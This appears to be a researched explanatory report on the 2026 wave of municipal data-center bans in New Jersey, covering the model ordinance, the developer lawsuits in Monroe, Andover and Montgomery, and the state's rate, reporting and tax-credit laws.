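The Pinelands Alliance offers towns a four-page model ordinance that amends their zoning codes to forbid data centers, and "any and all uses related to the same", in every zone. It defines a data center as a facility "used primarily for the storage, management, and processing of digital or electronic data", together with its servers, generators, substations and other equipment.

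The word "primarily" should allow a hospital or a bank to keep a server room in its own building. But the definition has no minimum size, so it would cover a 27,000-square-foot data center on Jersey Avenue as well as the 300-megawatt complex in Vineland. The reasons listed at the top of the ordinance are all about the largest data centers, with figures of 3 to 5 million gallons of water a day and 300 megawatts of electricity.

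The council adopts the ban in two readings, as it would a redevelopment plan, but the planning board has 35 days for its review instead of 45. At least ten days before the public hearing, the town clerk must notify the county planning board and the clerks of all adjoining towns. The council then votes, publishes a notice and files a copy with the county, and the ban takes effect at once. Notifying adjoining towns may help bans spread, because their clerks learn of each ban before it passes.

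Cherry Hill was considering a ban on data centers in July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that even under a ban, a developer could ask the zoning board for a use variance, which is permission for a use that the code forbids. The township's planner described this as generally the hardest land-use approval to get.

A ban on data centers can also change little, because many zoning codes already forbid any use they don't list. But an explicit ban rules out the argument that a data center is a kind of warehouse or light industry. That might have mattered in Vineland, where the published timeline lists no ordinance permitting the data center.

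New Brunswick's amendment covered only the 22 acres on Jersey Avenue, whereas Monroe Township passed both a site amendment and a township-wide ban. In March, Monroe's council introduced an ordinance to remove data centers from one redevelopment plan. A councilman objected that this was not a ban, while the mayor worried that a rushed ban would lose in court, according to Gadget Review's *Local Democracy vs. Big Tech*. Two weeks later, the council also introduced the township-wide ban. Food & Water Watch celebrated the two measures as separate wins in *Monroe Township, New Jersey Bans AI Data Centers* (2026).

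Some towns have added to the basic text. Collingswood's ban, which took effect in August, also covers "computing nodes", small units that a homeowner or shopkeeper might install to sell computing power to outsiders.

### Counting the bans

The published totals seem to show an explosion in August.

| Date (2026) | Total | Who counted | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August | more than 25 | Hayes | Bans passed, with at least a dozen more proposed |
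| 2 September | 93 | CRAN | Bans passed |
| 2 September | 109 | ANJEC and the Pinelands Alliance | Permanent and temporary bans, perhaps including some not yet passed |
| 2 December | more than 120 | Hayes, linking to ANJEC's list | Bans passed |

The August total comes from *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers* (Hayes, 2026). Going from 25 to 93 in four weeks would take more than two new bans a day. Some of the increase was real, since three towns passed bans on a single night that month. But Dziobek told Hayes that CRAN's coalition had helped to pass nearly 40 bans and that he had found the others through "deep research". So most of the increase was probably older bans that nobody had counted.

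The growth since September is just as hard to measure. It appears to be at least 27 bans counting from CRAN's 93. But Hayes linked the December total to a list kept by ANJEC, which already had 109 municipalities in September, and counting from 109 gives an increase of about a dozen. The September announcement, Pinelands Alliance's *From Pinelands to Highlands* (2026), is unclear about what it counted. In it, ANJEC's director referred to action to ban data centers "permanently or temporarily", and another passage mentions places that had "introduced or passed" bans. If the December list uses the same standard, fewer than 120 towns may have a permanent ban in force.

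About a fifth of the state's municipalities had acted by December under any of these definitions. Some gave up much more than others. Jersey City is on CRAN's list, but so is Asbury Park, which covers 1.4 square miles and whose mayor said it had no room for a data center.

### Whether New Brunswick started it

Dziobek told Hayes that the bans spread in a feedback loop, in which one town passes an ordinance and a neighbour passes the exact same text. There is good evidence that towns copied ordinances, but the text they copied did not come from New Brunswick.

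ANJEC posted a model ban for towns in Warren County, in northwestern New Jersey, in January 2026, a month before the New Brunswick vote. The Pinelands Alliance's model is nearly identical, and both titles contain the misspelling "desiginate". The Pinelands version also covers cities, adds wildlife habitat to what it aims to protect, and changes "rural character" to "character". James Kern, a Warren County commissioner, said in September that the county had given the model to all 22 of its municipalities "last year", which would mean 2025. Fourteen of them had since adopted an ordinance. Hayes reported that CRAN and the Pinelands Alliance drafted the language they shared with dozens of local lawmakers. If that language is the Pinelands model, the two groups mostly edited Warren County's model.

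Another town could not have turned New Brunswick's amendment into a ban by filling in a new name.

Other campaigns began independently. The Pinelands Alliance published its web page on data centers on 2 February, sixteen days before the vote. Pemberton Township, in the Pinelands, was the first municipality in the state to ban data centers, according to Gadget Review. Its councilman Harry Harper said that residents had been fighting warehouses there for a long time, and that one of them brought in a draft ordinance for the town's lawyers to polish. The exact date of Pemberton's ban is unclear, and it may have come shortly before or after New Brunswick's vote, but the warehouse fights Harper describes began much earlier.

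Many of the towns that acted against data centers had no project to stop. Chris Pollak, who introduced the ban in Jackson Township, said that nobody had been looking to build one there. No developer had approached Cherry Hill either. These councils were probably responding to a statewide change in opinion. *Data centers in Jersey?* (Wildstein, 2026) reported an October poll in which nearly three-quarters of New Jersey adults opposed a data center in their hometown. Asbury Park's mayor called the decision there "easy". A ban pleases most voters, and a town with no proposed data center gives up very little by passing one.

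The strongest argument that New Brunswick influenced other towns is CRAN's work after the cancellation. By the end of February, the group had a victory and a video that had appeared in millions of people's feeds. Within weeks it was meeting council members in Monroe, according to Follow South Jersey's *Data Center in Monroe Twp. Shuttered Before Development Starts* (2026), and in May it opposed a data center in Andover. Publicity from New Brunswick may well have brought it volunteers and invitations. But by Dziobek's own figures, more than half of the 93 bans passed without the coalition's help.

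Geography gives little support to the idea that New Brunswick's vote led other towns to pass bans. If it had, the nearest towns should have been among the first to follow. North Brunswick and East Brunswick did not act until August, and Insider NJ reported that they did so on the same night as Stafford Township, in another county. By then their residents had several other examples to follow. Videos of people berating Andover's officials had gone viral in the spring. In Kenilworth, residents who had learned of a data center only once it was under construction formed a group to warn other towns, and Brill (2026), in *Angry residents in this NJ town are seeking neighboring data center bans*, credits the group with winning some bans.

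The dates on which all the bans were first introduced would be a better test. A cluster in Middlesex County in March would suggest that New Brunswick prompted them, while an even spread across the state would suggest that electricity bills and general opinion did. The published totals don't break the bans down this way. On present evidence, New Brunswick publicised a movement that already had its legal text and some of its organisers, and the bans would probably have spread without it, perhaps more slowly.

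### The data center at Princeton Nurseries

South Brunswick, also in Middlesex County, is getting a data center more than twelve times as large as the one New Brunswick refused. The site once belonged to Princeton Nurseries, which left in 1995. The developer bought the property from Princeton University in 2024 and sought approval for a 341,273-square-foot data center on 143 acres of it, according to PrincetonInfo's *Mixed Use Complex Approved for Former Princeton Nurseries Site*. The developer had not disclosed how it would power the building when Data Center Dynamics covered the proposal ahead of a planning board meeting in March 2025.

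The project won approval that year, and construction began before the protests did. The Daily Princetonian's *‘You were supposed to protect us from this’* (2026) reported a growing backlash in October 2026, when the building was going up less than a mile from university research facilities.

As in Vineland, opponents could by then contest only a narrow decision. In *Stop the South Brunswick Data Center*, Climate Revolution Action Network asks people to write to the state's environmental department about an air permit for twelve diesel generators of 3,620 kilowatts each. Together the generators could supply about 43 MW, while the New Brunswick building would probably have drawn about 3 MW. A state senator got the comment period extended to 9 November. Refusing the permit could delay the opening, but the department is judging only the generators' exhaust.

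A nine-day campaign stopped the smaller building, while the larger one, with far more diesel exhaust and a far greater demand for power, is under construction. Whether residents knew about each project in time to oppose it explains much of the difference, but maybe not all of it. People were less used to objecting to data centers in early 2025, so a crowd might not have come even if every household had received a letter.

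### When a developer is safe from a new ban

A developer has a vested right when the law protects a project from rules that a town adopts later. In New Jersey this protection grows as the project advances, and buying land in the hope of a particular use generally gives none. Under the Municipal Land Use Law, the rules in force on the day a developer submits an application govern the decision on it, except for rules on health and public safety. In a 2018 case from Franklin Township, the state's Supreme Court decided that this protection applies only if the application includes the documents that the town's ordinance requires.

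Preliminary site plan approval protects the approved terms for three years, but it covers only what the planning board approved. *New Jersey Data Center Bans Draw a Second Developer Lawsuit* (McKillop, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, warns developers that approval for one use does not carry over to another.

A town that bans data centers before anyone applies therefore has no protected project to fight over. Cherry Hill's mayor, David Fleisher, gave this as a reason to act early, telling the Inquirer that once a developer applies, "legally it might be too late". Dziobek makes the same argument and points out that developers have sued only towns that already had a project. That is true of the three known lawsuits, partly because a company with no land in a town loses nothing when the town passes a ban, even a badly drafted one.

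### Monroe Township

Hexa Builders, a developer from Princeton, bought about 170 acres of farmland in Monroe for $5 million in 2022. The township adopted a redevelopment plan for warehouses there and added data centers to the plan in March 2025. That September, Hexa applied to build two warehouses totaling about 1.6 million square feet, and the planning board approved them on 8 January 2026. The approval was for warehouses, although Hayes describes it as preliminary approval for a data center of that size. Hexa says it had planned to eventually convert the larger warehouse into a data center.

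The council first tried to regulate data centers. In late January it asked the planning board to write standards on noise, water, emissions and other effects, which Hexa says it was ready to meet. The draft was on the council's agenda for 11 March, but the council pulled it and on 25 March introduced the repeal of the permission on Hexa's land. According to the lawsuit, Mayor Gregory Wolfe said that evening that officials would "deny any applications for that use" (quoted in Janoski, 2026, *Developer challenges Gloucester County data center ban on free-speech grounds*).

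On 8 April the council introduced the township-wide ban. Hexa submitted an amended application the same day, to turn one of its approved warehouses into a data center. The council adopted both ordinances on 22 April. The planning board declared Hexa's application incomplete on 12 May, and the ordinances took effect the next day.

Hexa sued on 5 June, seeking more than $300 million on each of twenty counts for the loss of the use of the land as a data center. That is sixty times what Hexa paid for the farmland. Its lawyer, Jim Maley, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*A South Jersey town banned data centers*, 2026) that the sum reflects the lost value of the project. Much of that value is hypothetical, since Hexa has no tenant for the building. In July the township moved the case from state to federal court, where its lawyer, Todd Gelfand, set out its defense in a letter asking permission to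 seek dismissal.

The free-speech claim has received the most attention. Hexa argues that a total ban on data centers burdens everyone's speech, because they carry email and social media and may soon carry much more communication through AI. It does not accuse Monroe of silencing the company itself. Gelfand replied that the ban controls whether someone may build and operate a building, regardless of the messages that pass through it. Ronald Chen, a professor of constitutional law at Rutgers, called the claim a long shot and told Janoski that accepting it would give every utility First Amendment protection and "make local government impossible".

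In November, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that has sued AI companies over chatbots, filed an amicus brief, which is an argument from someone who is not a party to the case. Olivier Sylvain of Fordham University and Laura Bingham of Temple University co-wrote it. They argue that building and operating a data center expresses nothing, and that data centers are general-purpose infrastructure, so Hexa's theory would also subject the zoning of power plants and warehouses to First Amendment review. They also argue that AI output is not automatically speech, but that question is much harder, and the judge could uphold a zoning rule without settling it.

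The free-speech claim will very probably fail, because Monroe's residents can still send email and use AI through servers elsewhere. Courts sometimes protect the tools of communication, and in 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink. But that tax fell almost entirely on the press.

Hexa claims that Monroe violated equal protection by treating it worse than builders of warehouses and other large projects with similar effects. Gelfand answered that Hexa had not identified a comparable project that got better treatment, and that its own complaint contains rational reasons to regulate data centers separately. In ordinary zoning cases a town needs only a rational reason, and a data center's power demand, cooling fans and backup generators should provide one. According to *New Jersey Data Centers at a Crossroads?* (McKillop, 2026), Hexa replied that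 data centers resemble other industrial uses the township allows and that officials acted out of hostility toward them. Courts are much less suspicious of hostility to a kind of building than of hostility to a group of people, so the claim will probably still fail.

Hexa also says the township treated it unfairly enough to violate due process. The federal appeals court for the region allows such claims only when the government's conduct "shocks the conscience." Gelfand argued that changing a policy under public pressure falls well short of that standard. It is hard to see how an elected council could function if such changes met it.

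The contract claim depends on whether Monroe promised Hexa a data center. The federal and state constitutions limit laws that impair existing contracts, but Gelfand replied that Hexa had not identified a contract that the ban impaired. The redevelopment plan is an ordinance, which a council can ordinarily amend. A signed redevelopment agreement that specifically allowed a data center would be much better evidence for Hexa than the plan.

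Hexa's strongest claims are its land-use claims under state law. Hexa argues that the ban was arbitrary, that the township gave inadequate notice of it, and that Monroe failed to "turn square corners", a New Jersey doctrine that requires government to deal fairly with the public. The council had asked for standards, received them, and dropped them within weeks because residents objected. Gelfand responds that a township may change its zoning in response to the public. McKillop agrees, but advises towns to leave a record of their planning reasons, and identifies the abandoned standards as the weak point in Monroe's case.

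The ban also contains two unusual clauses that are not in the Pinelands model. Under the first, no earlier approval or redevelopment agreement gives anyone a right to a data center. A township can't cancel protection that state law grants, so this clause matters only where Hexa had no such protection. The second makes it an offence to apply for approval of a data center, which seems difficult to defend because a variance application is the normal way to ask for an exception.

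The lack of a certificate may matter more to the outcome than any of these arguments. On 8 April the redevelopment plan still permitted data centers, so a proper application submitted that day would probably have been judged under the old rules. But the land is in the Pinelands, where a planning board may not treat an application as complete without a certificate of filing from the regional commission. Hexa admits that it did not get a new certificate for the data center but says that the one for the warehouses was enough. If the court disagrees, Hexa's argument for a vested right could fail, and by McKillop's reckoning so could seven of the twenty counts.

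Both sides have since said that state courts should handle at least some of the land-use claims. Maley asked in August to send them back first, and told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the constitutional claims depend on whether Monroe broke the land-use laws (*Monroe Township has requested the dismissal of a $300 million lawsuit*, 2026). The township wants the federal judge to dismiss the constitutional claims and then decline to hear the rest. The order matters because Hexa's hope of $300 million rests mostly on its civil-rights and contract claims. A court that finds a zoning ordinance invalid normally strikes it down without awarding the developer damages. The case was still open in early December.

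### Andover and Montgomery

Andover Township, in the north-west of the state, took almost the same steps as Monroe in less time. It added data centers to the permitted uses in a redevelopment zone in September 2025 and raised their height limit in April 2026. On 7 May, at a heated meeting, its governing committee introduced operating standards for them. Five days later it introduced a ban instead, which it adopted unanimously on 28 May.

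The mayor, Tom Walsh, told The Township Journal that the data center could have paid the township $5 million a year for 30 years. He told Hayes that he had been "naive" about how residents would react and that no amount of money was worth the division. He estimated that about 40% of the people at the 7 May meeting came from outside Andover.

National Land Developers, a Pennsylvania company that wanted to build the data center, sued in state court on 10 July. According to WRNJ's *Developer files lawsuit challenging Andover Township data center ordinance*, the company says that the ban had no valid land-use purpose, that the township failed to give proper notice, and that the land use board never sent the committee the report the law requires. The company asks the court to cancel the ban and award legal costs, and WRNJ mentions no damages figure. The complaint quotes the township's attorney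 as saying that the schedule left 16 days between the ban's introduction and adoption, although the board's review alone usually takes 30 to 45.

The company's strongest argument may be that the board approved the ban as consistent with the master plan after earlier supporting ordinances that allowed data centers. A vaguely worded master plan could be consistent with both the ban and the earlier ordinances, but the board would need to explain how.

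Andover replied that it had acted within its powers and had no interest in settling. InsiderNJ's *A Rocky Date with Data in Andover* reports that the landowner says it has nothing to do with the lawsuit and intends to build a warehouse. The township has since asked the court to dismiss the case, saying that the developer never formally served it with the complaint. The outcome is unclear. In December Hayes wrote that "at least two" towns were facing lawsuits and named only Monroe and Montgomery, which suggests that the Andover case may be over.

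E. Kahn Development owns a former Johnson & Johnson site in Montgomery Township, Somerset County, where the zoning allows offices, laboratories and light manufacturing. The company was already in a dispute with the township over housing. Preston (2026) reported in January that it was suing the planning board for refusing to hear its redevelopment plan. In May the township, which had never sought a data center, introduced an ordinance against both data centers and immigrant detention centers as a precaution.

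At the final vote on 18 June, the company's lawyer, Craig Gianetti, asked the township to evaluate data centers before prohibiting them. He argued that the site already had two 69,000-volt power lines, and that reusing an old factory was better than building on open land (Preston, 2026, *A New Jersey Town Draws a Line Against the AI Boom*). The township passed the ordinance unanimously. The company sued on 31 July, claiming that officials had no valid reason for the ban, according to The Montgomery News. According to Hayes, the claim is for $300 million, the same as in Monroe.

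Hayes also reports that the company had a pending application when the ban passed, but it was probably not for a data center. Local coverage describes an industrial development plan, which the township's planner called incomplete in May. If that was the only application, Kahn has a weaker claim to a vested right than Hexa does, though it can still argue that the ban was arbitrary. In September the township voted to study the site for redevelopment, which could eventually produce a new plan for the land and a way to settle the dispute.

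| Town | Ban adopted | Lawsuit filed | Days between | Damages sought | Application before the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monroe | 22 April | 5 June | 44 | More than $300 million | For a data center, judged incomplete |
| Andover | 28 May | 10 July | 43 | No figure reported | None reported for a data center |
| Montgomery | 18 June | 31 July | 43 | $300 million | Industrial plan, judged incomplete |

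The gaps are similar because New Jersey's court rules generally give people 45 days to challenge a local government's decision. Judges can extend the deadline, and they are more willing to do so when a case raises constitutional questions or matters of wide public interest. But the deadline has passed for most of the roughly 120 bans, which makes an early ban even safer from legal challenge. A developer who arrives in one of those towns next year will have to explain the delay before challenging the ban itself.

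### Whether a town may exclude an industry

Stephen Steglik, the mayor of Mount Laurel, thinks the bans are a mistake even where nobody has proposed a data center. At a council meeting in November, he called them "theater" and a proposed local ban "irresponsible". He told Hayes that municipalities "technically cannot ban specific types of industry" and that a ban would lead to a lawsuit. Hayes found that $6,500 of the about $50,000 raised by Steglik and a running mate came from Pennoni Associates, an engineering firm that does some work on data centers. Steglik said the firm had not approached the township about building one. The donations are a fair reason to ask about his motives, but they don't affect whether his legal argument is correct.

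Steglik states the argument too broadly. Zoning largely means keeping some uses out of some places, and New Jersey does not generally require every town to make room for every business. Matthew Hale, a political scientist at Seton Hall University, told Hayes that the towns are on firm legal ground because state law gives them so much control over land. Pennsylvania is stricter. North Penn Now reported that a different Montgomery Township, in that state, declared part of its own zoning invalid because it had no provision for data centers, an omission a court might have considered exclusionary.

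In 1975 New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled against Mount Laurel for using its zoning to keep out affordable housing, and the decision still shapes housing policy across the state. But the ruling rests on people's need for housing, so a data center company would have trouble claiming the same protection.

Beth McManus, a planner who advises New Jersey towns on zoning, takes a position between the mayor's and Dziobek's. She told Hayes that a ban does not automatically expose a town to a lawsuit, but that a town is "potentially in danger" of being sued and losing if it has not analysed why data centers are unsuitable there. On this view, the timing of a ban also affects who can challenge it.

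Her warning applies especially to bans that councils copy. Maley, Hexa's lawyer, said that nobody was giving scientific reasons for the bans and that "everybody's doing it". He has an interest in saying so, but his criticism fits a town that fills in the blanks of the model ordinance. Such a town adopts the same reasons as a town 80 miles away, including the water use of a giant data center, and applies them to buildings of any size. Maley is also one of Collingswood's three commissioners. He abstained when the borough voted on its ban, but suggested waiting six months so that its planner could consider standards first.

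Cherry Hill's planner made a better case, connecting the ban to goals in the township's master plan, such as creating jobs, and explaining that data centers use a lot of land, water and energy. His explanation gives a judge something local to review, though it was not a detailed study. A town with little open land or a fragile aquifer could do the same without much expense.

### Jersey Avenue under the same rules

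New Brunswick's decision was much less vulnerable to a lawsuit than Monroe's or Andover's. The permission for a data center on Jersey Avenue never took effect and nobody had applied to use it, so Amzak had no vested right to build one there. The usual 45 days to challenge the vote ended in early April, and no one has reported a lawsuit. Amzak also had little reason to sue, because the city had just allowed it to build at least 600 apartments.

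Amzak did not own an approved project when the city removed the data center. The council was still choosing among possible uses for the site, and the need for a park was a sound planning reason to change the plan. If Amzak had owned one, the city's published reasons might have seemed weak in court.

The rest of New Brunswick is less protected against data centers than North Brunswick or East Brunswick. A developer could find a zone whose rules arguably allow a data center and submit a complete application before the council acts. The existing rules would then probably govern the application. The council could prevent this with a citywide ban, at little legal risk as long as no one has applied. Copying the model unchanged would be unwise because its opening lines describe a master plan that protects farmland and scenic landscapes, and New Brunswick is a dense city with hardly any of either.

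## What New Jersey's government did instead of a moratorium

Governor Mikie Sherrill, a Democrat who took office in January 2026, rejected calls for a statewide moratorium on data centers. In July and August she signed laws on data centers' electricity rates, energy and water reporting, and tax credits, and her administration issued guidance for towns negotiating with developers. These measures would not have stopped the data center on Jersey Avenue, nor would the moratorium campaigners wanted, which would have applied only to much larger buildings.

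### The call for a statewide pause

Dziobek and Kratovil both wanted a statewide pause, and on 13 May about 60 environmental, labor and community groups asked Sherrill for one in a letter published by Food & Water Watch (2026). They urged her to use emergency powers to halt the approval and construction of data centers using at least 20 MW until the state had rules to protect customers, keep the grid reliable and limit environmental damage. Krosnowski described New Brunswick as the kind of outcome the groups wanted more of. But their moratorium would not have covered the building there, estimated at 3 MW, or the 14 MW version.

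The letter cited a Fairleigh Dickinson University poll in which 65% of registered voters favored a ban on new data centers until more power plants could be built. The letter set a different condition, new rules. Some of those voters might be satisfied if the state built gas plants quickly, which several of the groups would presumably oppose.

Campaigners also cite precedent. *New Jersey's history of moratoriums* (Tittel, 2026) counts at least 16 environmental moratoriums under ten governors since 1960. The list mixes temporary pauses with permanent bans, but two examples are close to what the groups wanted. Governor Brendan Byrne halted development in the Pinelands in 1978, and Governor Thomas Kean did the same for freshwater wetlands in 1987. Each pause led to a lasting law. Tittel also lists Governor Richard Hughes's 1962 emergency order against building on sand dunes, which a court struck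 down, showing the risk of acting by order.

### Sherrill's case for local decisions

The day after the letter's date, Sherrill said on a News 12 (2026) program that the state would make sure data centers "bring their own power". She announced a plan on 27 May. Her spokesman, Darwin Pham, later told Hayes that she had acted "instead of doing a three-year study", referring to a petition for a three-year moratorium.

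The governor's main argument is that towns differ. *Sherrill* (Kahn, 2026), a Politico report on an interview with her, quotes her as saying that data centers are probably inappropriate in some towns and that in others "it probably makes sense". Chris Pollak, who introduced Jackson Township's ban, agrees. He told Hayes he opposed a statewide moratorium because a data center might suit a community that wanted one. But Daniel Croson, a township committee member in Warren, told Hayes that anything short of a full moratorium was not enough.

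Dziobek replied that the state shouldn't leave "every town to fight them alone" (Knapp, 2026, *Sherrill acts on data centers. Critics want more*). Among environmental groups, the state directors of the Sierra Club and the League of Conservation Voters praised the August law, while Clean Water Action, Food & Water Watch and the Pinelands Alliance called for a halt.

Leaving the choice to towns makes most sense for noise and land use, because the people who choose also live with the result. It makes less sense for electricity, because the host town collects the developer's payments while customers elsewhere share the cost of serving the building. Sherrill's plan relies on the July law to deal with that problem.

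### Separate electricity rates for large data centers

The law Sherrill signed on 7 July requires the Board of Public Utilities to set standards for supplying large data centers. Each electric utility must then propose a separate class of rates for them.

The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026), a research group at Rutgers, describes the law as covering data centers that use at least 50 MW. But the New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 796* (2026), as the Senate amended it on 18 June, lets the board choose any threshold up to 50 MW. An earlier version of the bill fixed the threshold at 100 MW. The board must also add together data centers that share a site or an owner, so that a developer can't avoid the rules by splitting a 90 MW project into three.

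A large data center must guarantee that it will pay for at least 85% of the electricity supply it requests, normally for ten years. If it requests 100 MW and uses 50 MW, it still pays for 85 MW. It must also post a deposit or other security. These rules are meant to keep households from paying for a substation built for a data center that later closes or uses much less power than it requested. Developers must disclose similar requests they have made to other utilities, which should remove some duplicate projects from demand forecasts. In a grid emergency, utilities must cut power to large data centers before cutting it to homes.

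The law directs the board to "incentivize" new clean generation or storage, partly by giving connection priority to data centers that commit to it. The New Jersey Governor's Office's *Governor Sherrill Delivers All Four Pillars of Data Center Plan* (2026) overstates this when it says the law "requires data centers to bring their own clean energy". The office's July summary had used the weaker word "incentivize".

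The law's largest gap is the capacity market, through which data centers have raised New Jersey bills the most. The bill introduced in January would have protected customers from increases in capacity and energy rates as well as in the cost of wires. An Assembly committee removed capacity and energy from that clause in February. The committee may have wanted to avoid a conflict with federal regulators, who control wholesale prices, and the final text explicitly leaves their authority alone.

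The law could still reduce the need for capacity indirectly. Large data centers must commit to some flexibility, such as using less power at peak times. They can also pay other customers to cut their use, for example by funding batteries or efficiency work in other buildings, and count the savings against their own capacity obligations. The effect will depend on the board's standards, which are due by July 2027. Utilities then have 180 days to file their rates, so the new rates may not apply until 2028.

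A data center that gets a utility's approval before the new rates take effect will still move to them once they do. Data centers approved before 7 July 2026 don't have to give the 85% guarantee or post the deposit for the power already approved, which probably helps some of the largest projects under construction. Since new projects will fall under the board's rules anyway, there is less reason for a moratorium to protect customers while the board writes them.

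The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, said its members were willing to pay the full cost of their power, according to WHYY's *New Jersey Gov. Sherrill signs data center legislation*. It argued that protections should address specific cost risks and warned that the law could make the state less competitive. Some developers may go elsewhere because of the ten-year guarantee, but they would most likely be the ones least sure of using the power they requested, and losing them would benefit other customers.

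### Reports on energy and water

The law that Sherrill signed on 27 August covers data centers of every size. According to McKillop and McGowan (2026), in *New Jersey Enacts Water and Energy Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*, it exempts only those that health care providers use mainly for their own operations. Twice a year, operators must report their total energy use, the energy used for cooling and for computers, their water sources and their backup power. They must also report peak daily water use, which was not in the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 3379* (2026) as introduced. The addition is useful because a six-month total would hide the summer peak.

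Data centers that had operated for at least a year had to file by 27 November, and newer ones have until late February 2027. The requirement lasts three years, after which the board decides whether to make it permanent.

Accounts conflict over how much the public will see. McKillop and McGowan write that the board must post each report on its website within 30 days, and that only the extra efficiency figures from subsidised data centers are confidential. Nieto-Munoz (2026), in *Data centers must report water, energy use under new law*, reports that the state will summarise the data and that the law limits what it can release. The conflict probably comes from the wording of the bill. The introduced version required the board to publish the reports but, in the same paragraph, made information submitted under "this subsection" confidential without specifying which information it meant. McKillop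 and McGowan's reading makes more sense, since a duty to publish would be pointless if everything were secret. The first reports should show which account is right by the end of December.

Dziobek objected that operators submit their own figures without an independent audit, and that the law neither limits their use of power and water nor penalises those that drive up prices or pollute. He is right that reporting power and water use does not limit it. But New Jersey's debate has suffered from bad numbers, such as the shifting water estimates for Vineland, and measured figures would improve it even without an audit. The figures will come too late to help anyone oppose a particular data center, because it has no energy use to report until it is running.

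### The tax credits

Both figures, $250 million and $500 million, are correct. In 2024, under Sherrill's predecessor, Phil Murphy, the state set aside $500 million in tax credits for AI data centers. The first $250 million went to a project in Union County, according to Insider NJ's *Legislators Propose to End Tax Credit Incentive Program for AI Data Centers*. That is the Kenilworth project, whose tenant is the AI computing company CoreWeave. A commentary in The Jersey Vindicator objects that CoreWeave still has the award. The 2026 law took back the other $250 million, which the state had not promised to anyone.

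Seewald (2026) reported in *Legislature votes to eliminate $250 million in AI data center tax credits* that the Assembly passed the repeal 74–4 on 30 June. Kevin Egan, a Democrat from New Brunswick, cast one of the four votes against it. The bill's sponsors had first proposed using the money for energy storage and relief for households with high electricity costs. According to Seewald, the final version moved the money to other economic development projects, so the repeal ended a subsidy for the industry but did not directly lower electricity bills.

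### Guidance on community benefits agreements

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises a town or local group benefits such as noise controls, road repairs or money for schools. The New Jersey Department of Community Affairs' *LFN 2026-13* (2026), a notice sent to towns on 25 August, explains what to consider when negotiating one. The notice also covers land-use approvals, wage rules and property tax incentives for data centers in redevelopment areas. State agencies offer technical help, and NJEDA provides a template from another of its programs that towns can adapt.

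The guidance doesn't require a town to negotiate or a developer to agree. A town has the most bargaining power before it permits a data center. After that, its planning board can hardly reject a compliant design just because the developer won't pay for a community center. Sherrill announced the guidance in South Brunswick, which had already approved its own data center the year before. The town's mayor welcomed the guidance as a tool to hold data centers accountable.

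There are few good models for data center agreements. The Federation of American Scientists, cited on NJEDA's page, found only eight signed agreements nationwide, and only one, in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, was both complete and publicly posted. The page also includes a cautionary example from El Paso, Texas, which gave Meta an 80% cut in city property tax for 35 years. In 2026 the city council considered ending the deal but decided against it.

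### The bills still pending

In mid-September a state lawmaker introduced A5482, which would put a six-month moratorium on data centers over 10 MW. Kahn reported that it was one of more than a dozen data center bills lawmakers had announced. No vote on it had been reported by early December. The bill could still pass because the legislative session runs through 2027, but Sherrill's opposition makes it unlikely to become law soon. A six-month pause beginning in January 2027 would end around the time the board's rate standards are due and well before utilities have to file their rates.

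Another bill, *NJ S4402*, would do more to change how projects begin. Introduced in the New Jersey Legislature in June, it would require the developer of a data center of 25 MW or more to submit an assessment of the center's effect on resources to the State Planning Commission before applying to a town for site plan approval. Residents might then have real figures while the town was still deciding, although the town could already have permitted data centers in a redevelopment plan.

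### The New Brunswick building under these rules

| Measure | Size it covers | At 3 MW | At 14 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium the 60 groups requested | 20 MW or more | Exempt | Exempt |
| July rate law | The board decides, with a threshold of 50 MW at most | Almost certainly exempt | Probably exempt |
| August reporting law | Any size | Covered | Covered |
| Proposed six-month moratorium | Over 10 MW | Exempt | Paused |
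| Proposed resource assessment | 25 MW or more | Exempt | Exempt |

If the council had kept data centers in the redevelopment plan, the state would have learned how much power and water the building used, but only after it opened. The people at City Hall in February would still have had no published figure for its electrical load to use in their arguments.

Repealing the tax credits would have made little difference to the New Brunswick project. The program was for AI companies and large-scale AI data centers, so a 27,000-square-foot building might not have qualified. The credit was also capped at 0.1% of the investment for each new full-time job, so a $50 million building with ten such jobs could have received at most $500,000, or 1%.

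The guidance on benefits agreements could have been more useful to New Brunswick. Before the second vote, the city could have offered to permit the data center in return for a noise limit, an annual payment and the park. The council got the park without permitting the data center. None of the state's measures gives neighbors earlier notice of a redevelopment plan.

### New York's pause and Maine's veto

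New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for data centers of 20 MW or more on 4 June, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). The bill also contained permanent rules, including protections for household bills, labor standards and requirements to use renewable energy (French, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it at the time, but in July she ordered a one-year pause on new large data centers, the first statewide moratorium in the country.

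Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that by early December the bill was on its way to Hochul's desk, and its supporters were arguing that her order didn't go far enough. New York thus had only a pause, while New Jersey had permanent rules instead. Campaigners in each state had pointed to the other as an example. In June, Clean Water Action urged Sherrill to follow New York's legislature. A month later, the environmental law group Earthjustice told Hochul to "Be Like Mikie" in a press release, *Governor Hochul* (readMedia, 2026).

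Maine nearly acted first. Its legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on large data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*).

A pause would probably do less for electricity prices in New Jersey than in New York, because New York has its own grid and New Jersey shares PJM's with other states, as Silverman told Hayes. That weakens the argument that a moratorium would lower bills, but not the other arguments in the groups' letter. A pause would still spare residents the noise, diesel exhaust and local grid upgrades that come with a new data center.

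The cap on PJM's capacity prices, which Sherrill supported, has held down bills far more than a state moratorium could. The Market Monitor estimated the total saving at $13.1 billion. New Jersey's share, if proportional to its demand, would be roughly $1.3 to $1.6 billion.

Limits on data centers in Virginia would help New Jersey's electricity customers more than limits in New Jersey would. Sherrill told Politico that she had been frustrated with Virginia for "sucking all the power out of PJM" and had discussed her plan with Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger. In September, Spanberger announced a ban on nondisclosure agreements for data centers and limits on the kinds of power plant they can run on site. Neither measure would reduce how much electricity data centers take from the shared grid.

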